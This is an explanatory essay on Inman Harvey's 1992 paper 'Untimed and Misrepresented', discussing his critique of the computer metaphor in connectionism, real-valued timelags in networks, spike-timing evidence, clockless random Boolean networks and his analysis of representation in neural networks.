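# Inman Harvey's "Untimed and Misrepresented": a critique of connectionism and the computer metaphor

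## What is the computer metaphor, and how did neural networks inherit it?

Inman Harvey's *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992) is a short paper about connectionism, the use of networks of simple linked units to study cognition and build artificial intelligence (AI). Most people now call these neural networks, and they learn by changing the strengths of the connections between units. Around 1990, many researchers saw connectionism as the replacement for symbolic AI, the older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for things in the world. Harvey argued that connectionism had kept symbolic AI's assumption that a mind or brain is a device that computes outputs from inputs, which he called the computer metaphor. He blamed this metaphor for leading connectionists to ignore the time that signals take to travel between units and to speak of "representations" without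 saying who uses them.

The University of Sussex issued the paper in November 1992 as Cognitive Science Research Paper 245. *AISB Quarterly*, the periodical of a British AI society, printed it over eight pages in 1996, according to Harvey's own list, *Publications by Inman Harvey* (2024).

Harvey had an unusual career for an AI researcher. He went to Cambridge in 1966 to study mathematics, graduated in mathematics and philosophy, and stayed another year for a certificate in social anthropology, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2026) by his colleague Phil Husbands. From 1973 he ran an import-export business for twenty years, trading mainly with Afghanistan. He came to Sussex in 1988 as a mature student on a master's course, stayed as an academic, and helped to found evolutionary robotics, the design of robot controllers by repeated selection and random variation. He died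 on 5 June 2026.

He also had an early influence on the field he criticised. At school in Bristol he was close friends with Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. As a teenager, Harvey suggested to Hinton that a single memory might be spread across many brain cells, and that each cell might help to store many memories. Hinton told Husbands that this idea "drove my research for the next 60 years". Hinton had told much the same story in an interview with the podcast Theory and Practice, *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), and dated it to about 1966. Harvey was not opposed to neural networks and wanted people to study more kinds of them.

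### Symbolic AI and connectionism around 1990

A symbolic program might hold an expression meaning "the cup is on the tray" and a rule that whatever is on a thing moves when that thing moves. If the tray moves, the program can infer that the cup has moved too, because the rule operates on the form of the expression. The best-known defence of this approach against the connectionists is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They explain that symbolic models of mind, which they call "Classical", derive from the designs of Turing and von Neumann, which ordinary computers also descend from. The models need not copy those machines in detail, but they keep the basic idea that thinking consists of operations on symbols.

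A connectionist network contains no such expressions. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the "weight" of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on produces f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the w's are the weights and f is usually some kind of threshold. Learning changes the weights in response to feedback, and the weights are the network's only lasting memory. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, had made it practical to train networks with several layers. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that new books and conferences on the subject were appearing nearly every day, and that people were calling it a scientific revolution.

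They thought the revolution had not changed the important idea that some states of the mind encode states of the world. They called theorists who hold this idea Representationalists, and those who think psychology can do without it Eliminativists. They wrote that connectionists are "on the Representationalist side". One of their examples is a network that models the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some units stand for features of the cube in one orientation, and others for its features in the other. Units in the same group excite each other and inhibit their rivals, so the network settles into one of two stable states. The modeller labels each unit with what its activity stands for. Without the labels, the settling numbers would not be a model of seeing a cube.

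This is good evidence for Harvey because Fodor and Pylyshyn had no sympathy for his conclusion. They wanted to show that the two camps disagreed about the structure of mental representations, and that symbolic AI had the better account of it. To make that argument, they had to establish that both camps believed in representations, which is the belief Harvey attacks. But Harvey also needs both camps to share a belief in computation. That does not follow from a shared belief in representations, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionist processing looked very unlike what a conventional machine does.

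Eliasmith (1997), a critic of views like Harvey's, reports in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* that connectionists were unanimous in treating the mind as computational, and points to the title of a standard book by Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, *The Computational Brain*. In a footnote, Harvey cites a personal communication from Hinton that during the revival of neural networks, people put a lot of effort into persuading others that networks were doing computation, so that the field could gain respectability. If Hinton remembered correctly, connectionists adopted the computer metaphor partly to be taken seriously. But they adopted it less completely than Harvey suggests. Eliasmith also names several connectionists, including Paul Smolensky and John Hopfield, who already described their networks as dynamical systems, meaning sets of variables whose rates of change depend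 on their current values and on outside inputs.

### Two senses of "computer"

Harvey observes that metaphors for the mind tend to follow the technology of the day, from hydraulic machinery to telephone exchanges to computers. *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) dates the computer metaphor's dominance from John von Neumann's 1958 book *The Computer and the Brain*, and finds it still dominant in psychology and neuroscience more than sixty years later. Harvey worried that people had stopped noticing the metaphor, so he begins by asking what kind of computer they had in mind and identifies two kinds.

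One is the Turing machine, the abstract device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The marks on the tape at the start serve as the program, and together with the table they determine everything the machine does until it halts with its answer. If it never halts, something has usually gone wrong.

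The other is the machine on Harvey's desk, which was running a word processor. A word processor spends nearly all its time waiting for the user to press a key. When the user presses one, a character appears almost at once, and the program goes back to waiting, sometimes for a very long time. It should keep running until the user closes it, rather than halt with an answer.

Cognitivists, who hold that cognition is computation, claim that something with the power of a Turing machine is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Harvey suspects that they are actually picturing a word processor. He doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that a Turing machine gets one problem and stops when it has solved it, while an animal must keep dealing with whatever turns up. Anyone fitting an animal to the metaphor will therefore imagine a program that waits for an input, computes a response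 more or less instantly, and waits again. The animal's life becomes a series of such episodes, perhaps with several running in parallel.

This is Harvey's guess about what other people tacitly believe. He hedges it ("so I understand the computationalists to hold") and quotes nobody who says it. The systems researchers built lend it some support. In a classical robot, the sensors deliver data, one module turns the data into a model of the world, another uses the model to plan, and a third drives the motors. Then the cycle begins again. The most common type of connectionist network fits the description about as well. A pattern goes in, activity passes once through the layers, a classification comes out, and nothing more happens until the next pattern arrives.

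### What should go in the Black Box?

Harvey asks his main question about a robot to avoid the traditional puzzles about mind and body. The robot has to look after itself in some environment, and its "brain" is a Black Box wired to sensors and motors. Its behaviour should look intelligent, or at least sensible, and at a minimum it should stay in working order over a period of time. What should the builder put in the box?

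The computationalist's answer is something that computes appropriate outputs from inputs. Harvey notes a weaker version, in which the contents can be anything that an observer can interpret as carrying out such a computation. His own answer is a dynamical system, a physical process that runs continuously and that sensor input alters but never starts or stops. He proposed using artificial evolution to find suitable systems.

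This rests on Harvey's claim that cognition belongs to an organism together with the world it inhabits. He considers it a category error to describe cognition as something the brain does, because that credits one sort of thing with a property that only another sort can have. His later chapter *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* gives the example of a clock, which can run fast even though no cog or spring inside it is in a state of running fast. One could add that even studying the whole clock in a sealed room would not reveal whether it was fast, because that depends on how its hands compare with the time outside.

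The same chapter explains that by calling the opposing view Cartesian, Harvey meant that it assumes the world is a certain way independent of any observer, and that a mind's job is to find out about it from the outside. The name has little to do with Descartes's separate mental substance, which few scientists now accept. A robot built on the Cartesian paradigm is, in Harvey's phrase, a "little scientist-spectator" that collects information, reasons about it, and only then acts.

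### Can a dynamical system compute?

The most serious objection to Harvey's argument is that he uses "computation" too narrowly. Eliasmith raised this objection in 1997 against a similar argument by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, whose 1992 report Harvey cites.

Van Gelder's chief example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993), by a colleague of Harvey's at Sussex, explains it clearly. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve, and repeat. Both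 would keep the engine's speed steady, but Watt's governor has no separate stages of measuring and calculating. Its arm angle and the engine speed continuously affect each other. Van Gelder proposed that minds are more like Watt's governor than the computational one.

Eliasmith replied that van Gelder had confused computation in general with the manipulation of symbols. Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, treated symbol systems as one special kind of computer. Churchland and Sejnowski went much further and called any physical device a computer if its states cause transitions to other states. By that definition, a connectionist network computes however rich its dynamics are, and there is no longer a distinction between computational and dynamical theories of mind. Wheeler also accepts Marco Giunti's result that computational systems are a special class of dynamical system, so calling the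 brain a dynamical system cannot by itself show that it isn't a computer.

Harvey's paper offers a kind of reply, though he wrote it five years before Eliasmith's article and was addressing a cruder mistake. He mentions using his desktop computer to calculate the path of a cricket ball, and later points out that one can calculate the ball's parabola without supposing that the ball is some form of computer. Wheeler quotes a similar remark by the roboticist Randall Beer, that people who simulate fluids on computers do not conclude that the fluids are computing. In general, being able to compute what a thing will do does not show that the thing itself is computing. This matters for the Black Box because Harvey expected to simulate his dynamical networks on ordinary computers, which a critic might have taken as a concession to the computer metaphor.

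The ball is also a problem for the broad definition. It has physical states, and each brings about the next. If that is enough, the ball is a computer and so is nearly everything else, and we learn very little about brains from the claim that they compute. Van Gelder had made a similar point in 1992 to critics who said that the Watt governor performs an analogue computation. According to Wheeler, he was happy to grant this in the loose sense. But he denied that the governor manipulates representations, which is the sense of computation that had made it look like an explanation of thought.

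A defender of the broad definition could reply that Churchland and Sejnowski wrote of a "device", and that a brain is a device for something, while a ball in flight is not obviously one. A brain's states help to keep an animal alive, and some of them vary with things in the surroundings that the animal needs to deal with. Nothing comparable is true of the ball. The cricket ball example therefore shows that a thing's behaviour can be computed without the thing itself computing, but it doesn't show whether the brain computes. To settle that, one would have to know whether anything inside a brain or a network stands for something, and to whom, a question Harvey presses in his discussion of representation.

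Much of this disagreement is about a word, and the two sides are closer on the practical question than they sound. Eliasmith rejects van Gelder's theory but suggests that the article may be most useful as an argument that more connectionists should study the complex dynamics of cognition, which is much the same as what Harvey was asking for.

### The limits Harvey set himself

Harvey does not argue for his view of cognition in this paper. He says that believers in the Cartesian paradigm rarely defend it in papers that assume it, and he claims the same freedom for the alternative. For the arguments, he refers readers to other writers, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the psychologist James Gibson, and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and warns that they would not necessarily agree with one another. His claim that it is a category error to locate cognition in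 the brain therefore depends on their work, and the paper gives readers who reject that work no other reason to accept the claim.

Harvey concedes that connectionist networks can do parallel computation, that it may be useful to interpret some parts of the human brain as doing it, and that engineers may have reason to build it into intelligent machines. He objects to treating computation as the only way to understand networks, a habit which he says "has severely limited the types of networks investigated". This is a claim about what researchers had tried by 1992, so a convinced computationalist could accept it, and readers can check it without first deciding what a mind is.

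Harvey was less careful in *Cognition is not computation; Evolution is not optimisation* (1997), where he allowed that networks can serve as computational devices but said flatly that cognition requires dynamical systems instead. Looking back over a century of AI, Harvey (2024) credited deep learning to the cybernetic tradition, which he counted as his own, rather than to the computational one. By then his complaint was about the problems people set for AI. He wrote that people were still building tools for humans to use, with no agency or motivations of their own.

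## Why does it matter how long signals take?

A computer program fixes the order of its steps, but formally, it doesn't matter how long each step takes. A machine half as fast would give the same answer later. Harvey remarks that the steps on his own machine only had to be fast enough that he didn't get bored, and that ideally a program would finish at once unless it got stuck in a loop. Animals do depend on how long their signals take, so a cricketer whose nervous system ran at half speed would miss the ball.

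### Two kinds of network

If a network is a parallel computer, its designer will want every process to be as short as possible. But the processes can't be instantaneous, because parallel computations have to stay in step with each other. Harvey thought this left connectionists with two ways of handling time.

One is the clocked network, in which every signal takes exactly one unit of time to pass from node to node, including the time a node needs to compute its output, so all the nodes update together. Harvey's examples are networks trained by backpropagation and Elman networks, which feed their previous internal activity back in with the next input. An Elman network can use the earlier words of a sentence to interpret a later one, but it can't detect a pause between words unless someone supplies the pause as an extra input.

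In the other kind, which includes Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines, one randomly chosen node updates at a time. A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states, and if it starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, it usually settles into the original. Harvey considered this kind closer to a dynamical system, but complained that researchers used only the final state, as a memory or a classification for some larger computation, and ignored the route and the time taken to reach it. He also thought it no coincidence that random updating makes these final states, called attractors, far easier to analyse.

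### A timelag for every link

Harvey wanted people to study a broader class of networks, in which the timelag on each link is a real number that may be fixed or may vary as the weights do. He describes the rule in words. As an equation it is:

aᵢ(t) = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ) )

Here aᵢ(t) is the activation of node i at time t, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from node j to node i, τᵢⱼ is that link's timelag, and f is the usual threshold function. This is the weighted sum of an ordinary connectionist unit, except that each input is the sending node's activation at time t − τᵢⱼ. The equation has no separate term for a node's processing time, because one can add that time to the lags of its links.

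If every lag is 1 and time moves in whole ticks, the rule becomes aᵢ(t) = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ(t − 1) ), which is the clocked network. Networks with random updating don't fit the equation with fixed lags. *Rhythmic and Non-rhythmic Attractors in Asynchronous Random Boolean Networks* (Di Paolo, 2001) describes their lags as having the same average everywhere but varying between nodes and from one step to the next.

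Predicting a network takes much more information when its signals have individual lags. For a clocked network, the current activation of each node is enough. With individual lags, some signals are always in transit, so prediction requires a record of every node's activity going back as far as the longest lag.

The lags can affect whether a node fires. For example, suppose nodes A and B both send signals to node C. A's signal takes 5 milliseconds to arrive and B's takes 2, and C fires only if both arrive together.

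| A fires at | B fires at | A's signal arrives at | B's signal arrives at | Does C fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 3 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms | Yes |
| 3 ms | 0 ms | 8 ms | 2 ms | No |
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 5 ms | 2 ms | No |
| 0 ms | 10 ms | 5 ms | 12 ms | No |

In the first and last rows, A fires before B, but C fires only in the first. C therefore responds both to the order in which A and B fire and to the interval between them, which must match the 3-millisecond difference between the two lags. If both lags were 1 millisecond, C could detect only A and B firing at the same time.

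### Is a clock a simplification?

Harvey anticipated the reply that all models simplify and that connectionists would deal with time later. He answered that a clock is simple to describe but complicated to build. An engineer has to deliver each tick to every node at the same moment, even though the nodes are at different distances from its source. Each node must hold its old output steady until the others have read it, and the ticks must be far enough apart for the slowest signal to arrive. A network without a clock needs none of this machinery. Harvey concluded that clocked networks are a complicated special case and, if anything, should be the ones left for later.

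This is a good argument for anyone who builds physical networks or models real nervous systems. Harvey's colleague Adrian Thompson later evolved a working electronic circuit with no clock. The argument is weaker against the many connectionists who ran simulations on ordinary computers, where a clocked network is easier to handle. Harvey himself says that networks with individual lags are harder to analyse.

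A connectionist could also point out that a clocked network can imitate the example. Suppose each tick lasts 1 millisecond, and there are four relay nodes between A and C and one between B and C, which only pass on what they receive. A's signal then takes five ticks and B's takes two, so C fires in the same cases as before. A lag of 2.5 milliseconds would require a tick of half a millisecond and more relays. Any physical node will treat two signals as simultaneous if they arrive close enough together, so the clocked version loses nothing once its tick is shorter than that tolerance.

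Carlos Gershenson's *Classification of Random Boolean Networks* (2002) generalizes this to networks of on-off nodes that each update at their own fixed interval. Adding m nodes to count the ticks, where 2ᵐ is at least the least common multiple of the intervals, gives a clocked network that behaves exactly like the original. If the intervals are 3, 4 and 5 ticks, the least common multiple is 60, so six extra nodes are enough. Every node may then need inputs from the counting nodes too, which Gershenson warned could make the network much more complex.

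Harvey objected to which networks people studied and never said that a clocked network couldn't compute the same thing, so none of this refutes him. Lengthening a lag slightly in his network only requires changing a number. In the relay version, it requires adding nodes and connecting them, which a learning procedure that adjusts only weights can't do. Researchers who start with clocked networks may therefore fail to find solutions that depend on timing, even though a clocked version of each solution exists.

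### Spike timing in the brain

Neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses. If the rate of spiking carries the information, a modeller can replace a neuron's spikes with a single number, as connectionists usually did. This sort of code depends on which neurons fire and how fast, and the 2025 *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* calls it neuroscience's dominant default assumption. Harvey thought the assumption very useful for early sensory processing but "perverse" as a theory of the whole brain. He cited a 1982 book by the neurophysiologist Moshe Abeles that discusses experiments suggesting that the timing of individual spikes can be critical.

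*Precise Spiking Motifs in Neurobiological and Neuromorphic Data* recounts that Abeles wanted to know whether neurons in the cortex add up their inputs over time or detect coincidences among them. He proposed that coincidences could carry activity along a "synfire chain", in which one group of neurons fires almost simultaneously and its spikes arrive together at the next group, which then fires in turn. The review *Time Is of the Essence* describes synfire chains as networks of delay paths and coincidence detectors, in which the detectors add up spikes over a few milliseconds at most. Node C in the example is a detector of this kind. If a chain loops back on itself, the activity can sustain itself and might serve as a short-term memory.

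The evidence for precise timing is now much stronger than it was in 1992. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, review three decades of work, starting with a 1995 experiment by Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski. When Mainen and Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same rapidly fluctuating current into a cortical neuron, it produced spikes at the same moments to within about a millisecond. With a constant current, the spike times varied a great deal.

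A neuron's spikes might be precisely timed without that precision carrying any information, so researchers also measure how coarsely they can record spike times before they lose information about the stimulus. According to Panzeri and colleagues, this limit is 2 to 5 milliseconds in the part of the cortex that handles touch, 5 to 10 for hearing, 10 to 100 for vision and smell, and over 100 for taste. In one study of how a rat's neurons signal which whisker has been moved, each neuron typically fired at most one spike in the 30 to 40 milliseconds that carried the information. With so few spikes, there is hardly a firing rate to measure, and the information is mostly in the timing of the first spike.

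Animals can also use these differences. Experimenters trained rats to distinguish between electrical stimulation of two nearby sites in the cortex at the same time and stimulation slightly offset in time. The rats could detect offsets of 1 millisecond in the touch area, 3 in the hearing area and 15 in the visual area. In a texture task, millisecond spike timing was more closely related to correct choices than spike counts over tens of milliseconds were. Another study of touch found the reverse, with slower firing rates matching behaviour better. In most of this work, researchers observed spikes without altering them, and Panzeri and colleagues say that testing whether timing causes behaviour will require manipulating spikes precisely.

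Harvey was right that timing matters, but his concession about early sensory processing now looks like a mistake. Neurons near the sense organs carry information with a precision of a few milliseconds or better, while the cortex is generally slower. To accumulate evidence and reach decisions, the brain seems to need signals that stay stable for hundreds of milliseconds or even seconds. *Bracket Coding*, a 2026 paper on vision, describes rate coding as still influential and the question of what spikes represent as unresolved.

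Synfire chains themselves have had a more mixed reception. Their supporters look for precisely timed patterns that recur across many neurons more often than expected by chance, and the result depends heavily on how they estimate chance. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* tried six methods on recordings from two monkeys' motor cortex. One common method, which shifts each spike by a small random amount, gave 203 significant patterns for one monkey and 121 for the other. The other five gave between 7 and 14 for each monkey.

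The best biological example of the network Harvey had in mind is in the zebra finch, a songbird. A brain area called HVC controls the timing of its song, and each of about 20,000 neurons there fires a short burst at one moment in the song. Egger, Tupikov and colleagues (2020), in *Local Axonal Conduction Shapes the Spatiotemporal Properties of Neural Sequences*, compared two models of how activity passes between these neurons. In one, the neurons driving each burst fire simultaneously, as in a synfire chain. In the other, they fire at different times, but their connections have different delays, so the signals arrive together. The first model predicts that bursts across the population will cluster at intervals of about 6 milliseconds, while the second predicts that they will be spread smoothly over time.

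Egger and colleagues recorded 291 neurons in five singing birds, timed the bursts to within a millisecond, and found that the burst times were spread smoothly. The delays appear to come mainly from axons, the fibres that carry spikes. Paths from a cell body to its connections within HVC were about 0.2 to 1.3 millimetres long, and spikes travelled at an estimated 0.19 millimetres per millisecond, which gives delays of roughly 1 to 7.5 milliseconds per link. They attribute about half the duration of the sequence to these delays. The team estimated the speed from thicker axons because the local ones were too thin to record from.

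This result counts against the synfire chain in HVC, but it supports the wider point for which Harvey cited Abeles. A synfire chain that moves in regular steps behaves like a clocked network, whereas the finch's circuit depends on individual lags. HVC may be a special case, since song demands unusual precision. Egger and colleagues estimated a nearly identical range of delays in part of a rat's cortex, though nobody yet knows whether the rat uses them. Barn owls do use delays to locate sounds. Axons from the owl's two ears form delay lines that let it detect tiny differences in when a sound reaches each ear. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described this in 1988, four years before Harvey's paper.

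### Random networks without a clock

In *Time Out of Joint* (1997), Harvey and Terry Bossomaier tested what a clock contributes to a well-known model, the random Boolean network. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had used these networks to represent genes that switch each other on and off. Each network has N nodes, which are either on or off. A randomly filled table determines each node's next state from the current states of K others, chosen at random. Kauffman updated all the nodes at the same time. A network clocked this way has a finite number of states and no randomness once it is running, so it must eventually settle into a single state or a repeating cycle. Kauffman compared these outcomes, called attractors, to cell types. With K = 2, the number of attractors grew roughly as the square root of N, which resembled how the number of cell types in an organism grows with genome size.

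Harvey and Bossomaier removed the clock. As Di Paolo explains, they repeatedly picked a node at random and updated it, so in N updates some nodes might be updated several times and others not at all. Using numerical experiments and some general arguments, they found that the networks now tended strongly to settle into a single fixed state. The average number of attractors was small and no longer depended on the size of the network, so Kauffman's parallel with cell types no longer held.

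A network's state is fixed if every node's table leaves that node unchanged. For random tables, the chance of this is one half for each node, or (1/2)ᴺ for all N nodes. There are 2ᴺ possible states, so on average a network has one fixed state, whatever its size. The fixed states are the same with or without a clock, because a node that its table leaves unchanged won't change no matter when it updates.

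A clock makes exact cycles possible, and random updating rules them out. If a cycle requires a node to change within N updates of an N-node network, the node has a (1 − 1/N)ᴺ probability of never being updated, which is about 37% when N is large. Random updating still allows "loose attractors", sets of states that the network wanders among without leaving. *Stable and unstable attractors in Boolean networks* describes how a clock can create false order by keeping two parts of a network in step even if no connection links them.

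Gershenson disputed the conclusion in his 2002 paper. Harvey and Bossomaier had removed the clock and made the updating random at the same time. Gershenson separated the two changes by giving each node its own fixed updating schedule, then compared 1,000 small networks of each type. The unclocked but predictable networks had nearly as many attractors as the clocked ones, so most of the difference came from the randomness. He agreed that modellers must justify a clock, but thought that Kauffman's result about cell types probably held with minor adjustments.

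This matters for the 1992 paper because the fixed lags in Harvey's equation aren't random either. The 1997 experiment shows that a clock can produce misleading results, but not what networks with individual fixed lags will do. Greil, Drossel and Sattler came closer to testing this in *Critical Kauffman networks under deterministic asynchronous update* (2007). They added fixed delays at one or more nodes and found fewer attractors as the number of delays rose. Randomly updated networks can still have rhythm, however. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to find such networks, with 16 to 64 nodes, that returned to roughly the same state at roughly regular intervals.

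Gershenson (2004), in *Updating Schemes in Random Boolean Networks*, defended clocked networks for general theory because they are simpler and give results similar to those of other predictable schemes. But he added that a model of a particular biological network should use that network's own timing, so most of Harvey and Bossomaier's demand still stands.

### Had connectionists neglected time?

Harvey writes in the abstract of the 1992 paper that networks with real-valued timelags were "being ignored", which is too strong. In 1989 Alexander Waibel and colleagues had published a time-delay neural network for recognising speech sounds. Its units received the current slice of sound and several earlier ones, each through its own weight, so the network could detect how a sound changed over time. In the same year Barak Pearlmutter showed how to train recurrent networks whose activations change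 continuously, and taught them to trace repeating paths. Harvey mentions neither, though he credits a 1986 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg and Elie Bienenstock as a pioneering attempt at a theory that includes timelags.

Waibel's delays were whole numbers of time slices, so his network was still clocked, and the delays did much the same job as relay nodes would. Pearlmutter's networks had no clock, so they come closer to being a counterexample. Networks like his, with continuous time and feedback, became a standard tool for the evolved robots that Harvey and others later built. In his conclusion, Harvey says more cautiously that "for the most part" researchers had analysed only two classes of network, and these examples don't contradict that. Connectionists had worked on time, but few treated the lag on each link as something to adjust in its own right.

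### Order and duration in current AI

Language models receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, along with each token's position. The sequence doesn't record how much time passed between tokens, yet language models now write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems. Their success shows that AI in general can advance without real-valued time, though Harvey's complaint was about networks for robots and animals.

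Duration becomes a problem when a language model works as an agent on a long task, operating software or machinery. Two messages a second apart look the same to the model as two messages a week apart, unless the surrounding software writes the time into the text. The situation may also change while the model is processing. In office work, timestamps and time limits often handle this well enough by turning duration into one more item in the sequence the model reads. They are less help to a robot trying to catch something, which is closer to the case Harvey cared about.

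Few researchers still work on networks that compute with timing. *Synaptic facilitation and learning of multiplexed neural signals*, from October 2025, calls it surprising that machine intelligence has made so little use of timing codes, given their capacity and resistance to noise. Some researchers train spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as neurons do, by adjusting the delay on each link along with its weight. Harvey proposed nearly the same thing, but he wanted evolution to set the delays.

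A more widely applicable design is the Continuous Thought Machine, from the company Sakana AI. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) start from a complaint much like Harvey's, that most deep learning leaves out the timing of neural activity. Each neuron in their design has its own small network, which computes the neuron's next state from a record of its recent past. The machine can also stop early on easy problems and run longer on hard ones.

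The Continuous Thought Machine produces its output from the way pairs of neurons vary together over time. According to *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a follow-up paper, it multiplies the two neurons' activity at each past step and adds up the products, weighting older steps by a decay rate it learns for each pair. This gives timing a much larger role than it has in an ordinary network. But by Harvey's classification the machine is still a clocked network, because its neurons update together, one internal step at a time, and each neuron keeps its own record of the past, with no separate lag for each link.

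## When does something inside a network represent anything?

Harvey also complained that connectionists talked about representations inside their networks without saying who used them. He traced the habit to a belief that what a symbol stands for doesn't depend on who is interpreting it. The belief does little harm in mathematics, because mathematicians have all learned the same conventions and don't need to specify who is using the symbols. Harvey thought it did a lot of harm in discussions of neural networks, where people hadn't agreed on any conventions.

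Harvey tested claims about representation against the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". P is the symbol, Q is whoever uses it, R is what it stands for, and S is whoever it is meant for. In ordinary cases, all four are easy to identify.

| P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red traffic light | The traffic authority | An instruction to stop | Drivers |
| A beckoning finger | The person beckoning | "Come here" | The person watching |
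| The program variable pop_size | The programmer | The size of a population | The programmer and other users |

Harvey observed that Europeans and Americans beckon with a finger, while Turks hold a hand out flat and flap it downwards. The shape of neither gesture determines its meaning, so the people who use it must share a convention. Harvey therefore asked anyone who claims to have found a representation to name its users and at least suggest how their convention arose. His argument doesn't depend on his other example, the doubtful claim that a red light meant "go" in Mao's China. Red Guards did campaign for the change in 1966, but by most accounts the premier, Zhou Enlai, talked them out of it, and Harvey dropped the example when he reused the passage in 2005.

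Harvey probably asked for too much in requiring a convention. A map resembles the land it shows, and a stranger can often work out how to read it without learning an arbitrary code. But a map still needs a reader, so the requirement for a Q and an S still holds even where the requirement for a convention looks weak.

People read the variable pop_size, but a program also contains variables that no user looks at, such as a counter called i. Harvey says that the programmer pictures the program as a staff of little people, some keeping count and others looking after the variables, and that i represents the count to these little people. The metaphor is harmless because the program's listing shows which parts the programmer had in mind.

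### Dividing up a network

A trained network has no such listing. It consists of nodes, links, weights, activations and a rule for updating them. The connectionist decides what the input and output nodes stand for, just as the programmer does for pop_size. Harvey thought we could speak of representation in the hidden nodes in a principled way only if an observer divides the network into modules and treats the activity that passes between them as messages. He called this division a decomposition. The sending module is then Q and the receiving module is S.

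A small example is a network that computes exclusive-or, meaning its output should be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One hidden node computes OR by turning on when the inputs add up to more than 0.5. Another computes AND in the same way, with a threshold of 1.5. The output node subtracts the AND node's activation from the OR node's and turns on if the result is above 0.5.

| Inputs | OR node | AND node | Output |
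|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the observer cuts the network between its layers. The hidden layer then uses the OR node's activity to represent to the output node that at least one input is on. Now suppose the observer, without changing the network, groups the OR node with the output node in one module and the inputs with the AND node in another. The AND node's activity still crosses the boundary, and it represents to the module containing the output node that both inputs are on. The OR node's activity now stays inside its module, so it no longer represents anything to anyone.

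There are 15 ways to divide these five nodes into two groups, and 524,287 ways to divide twenty. Some divisions might be more natural than others, such as those with many links inside each module and few between modules. Harvey pointed out that the most popular division, into layers, usually fails this test. In the exclusive-or network, all six links run between layers. He concluded that "this network contains representations" is a rather too terse shorthand for saying that the speaker proposes some way of dividing it into modules.

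Harvey applied this reading to a founding text of connectionism, *Distributed Representations* (1986). In it, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrast the simplest scheme, which uses one unit for each thing represented, with schemes in which each thing corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Harvey complained that they never specify what is representing something to what, but he found that the chapter makes sense if the layers are the unstated users of the representations. This reading also fits a companion chapter well. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) write that a network without hidden units has no internal representation, and such a network has no layer between the input and the output to send or receive one.

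But Hinton and colleagues begin with a network and "some entities to be represented", which suggests a designer who has a list of entities and chooses a code for them. On that reading the designer is Q, as with pop_size. Harvey's reading is more useful for networks whose hidden nodes get their roles from training, because nobody chose the code.

Harvey's argument shows only that the observer chooses which correlations and causal relations in the network to call messages. The relations themselves stay the same however the observer groups the nodes. The OR node is on exactly when at least one input is on, and the network will fail if someone disables that node. Harvey could accept this, since he objected to the terminology. In his 2005 chapter, he asked people to keep mental terms out of physical descriptions altogether. For instance, a roboticist shouldn't label an infrared sensor's output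 "distance-to-wall", because the voltage also depends on the ambient light and the wall's material.

The 2005 chapter otherwise repeats the argument almost word for word, and adds that Harvey knew of no well-defined alternative to his definition. In 1992 he had offered one careful sense of "representation" and treated the rest as confusion, but he was more conciliatory in *Misrepresentations* (2008). Its abstract attributes much of the controversy to people using the word in several, often incompatible, senses, and recommends "linguistic hygiene" so that they can get on with the real problems.

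### Does a network need representations?

According to Harvey, an observer can always divide a network into modules and call whatever passes between them a representation, but this may not help anyone understand the network. He says that whether it helps in a given case has to be settled by experiment.

Harvey gives two reasons to expect that it often won't. One comes from David Marr, a founder of the computational study of vision, who in 1977 sorted theories in AI into two types. With a Type 1 theory, one can break a problem into parts and write an algorithm that solves it. A Type 2 theory covers a problem solved by many processes acting at once, whose interaction has no simpler description than itself. Marr preferred Type 1 theories where they exist, and Harvey agrees, but adds that nothing guarantees they do. He compares the brain to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which needed thousands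 of hours of computation to check many special cases and which nobody can take in as a whole. If parts of the brain are like that, any division of them into modules will be arbitrary, and talking about messages will have little point.

His other reason is anatomical. In computational accounts, information tends to flow only one way between modules, and any loops tend to stay inside a module. Yet in primates, the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, receives far more fibres from the visual cortex than from the retina. Harvey asked how a computationalist could make sense of this.

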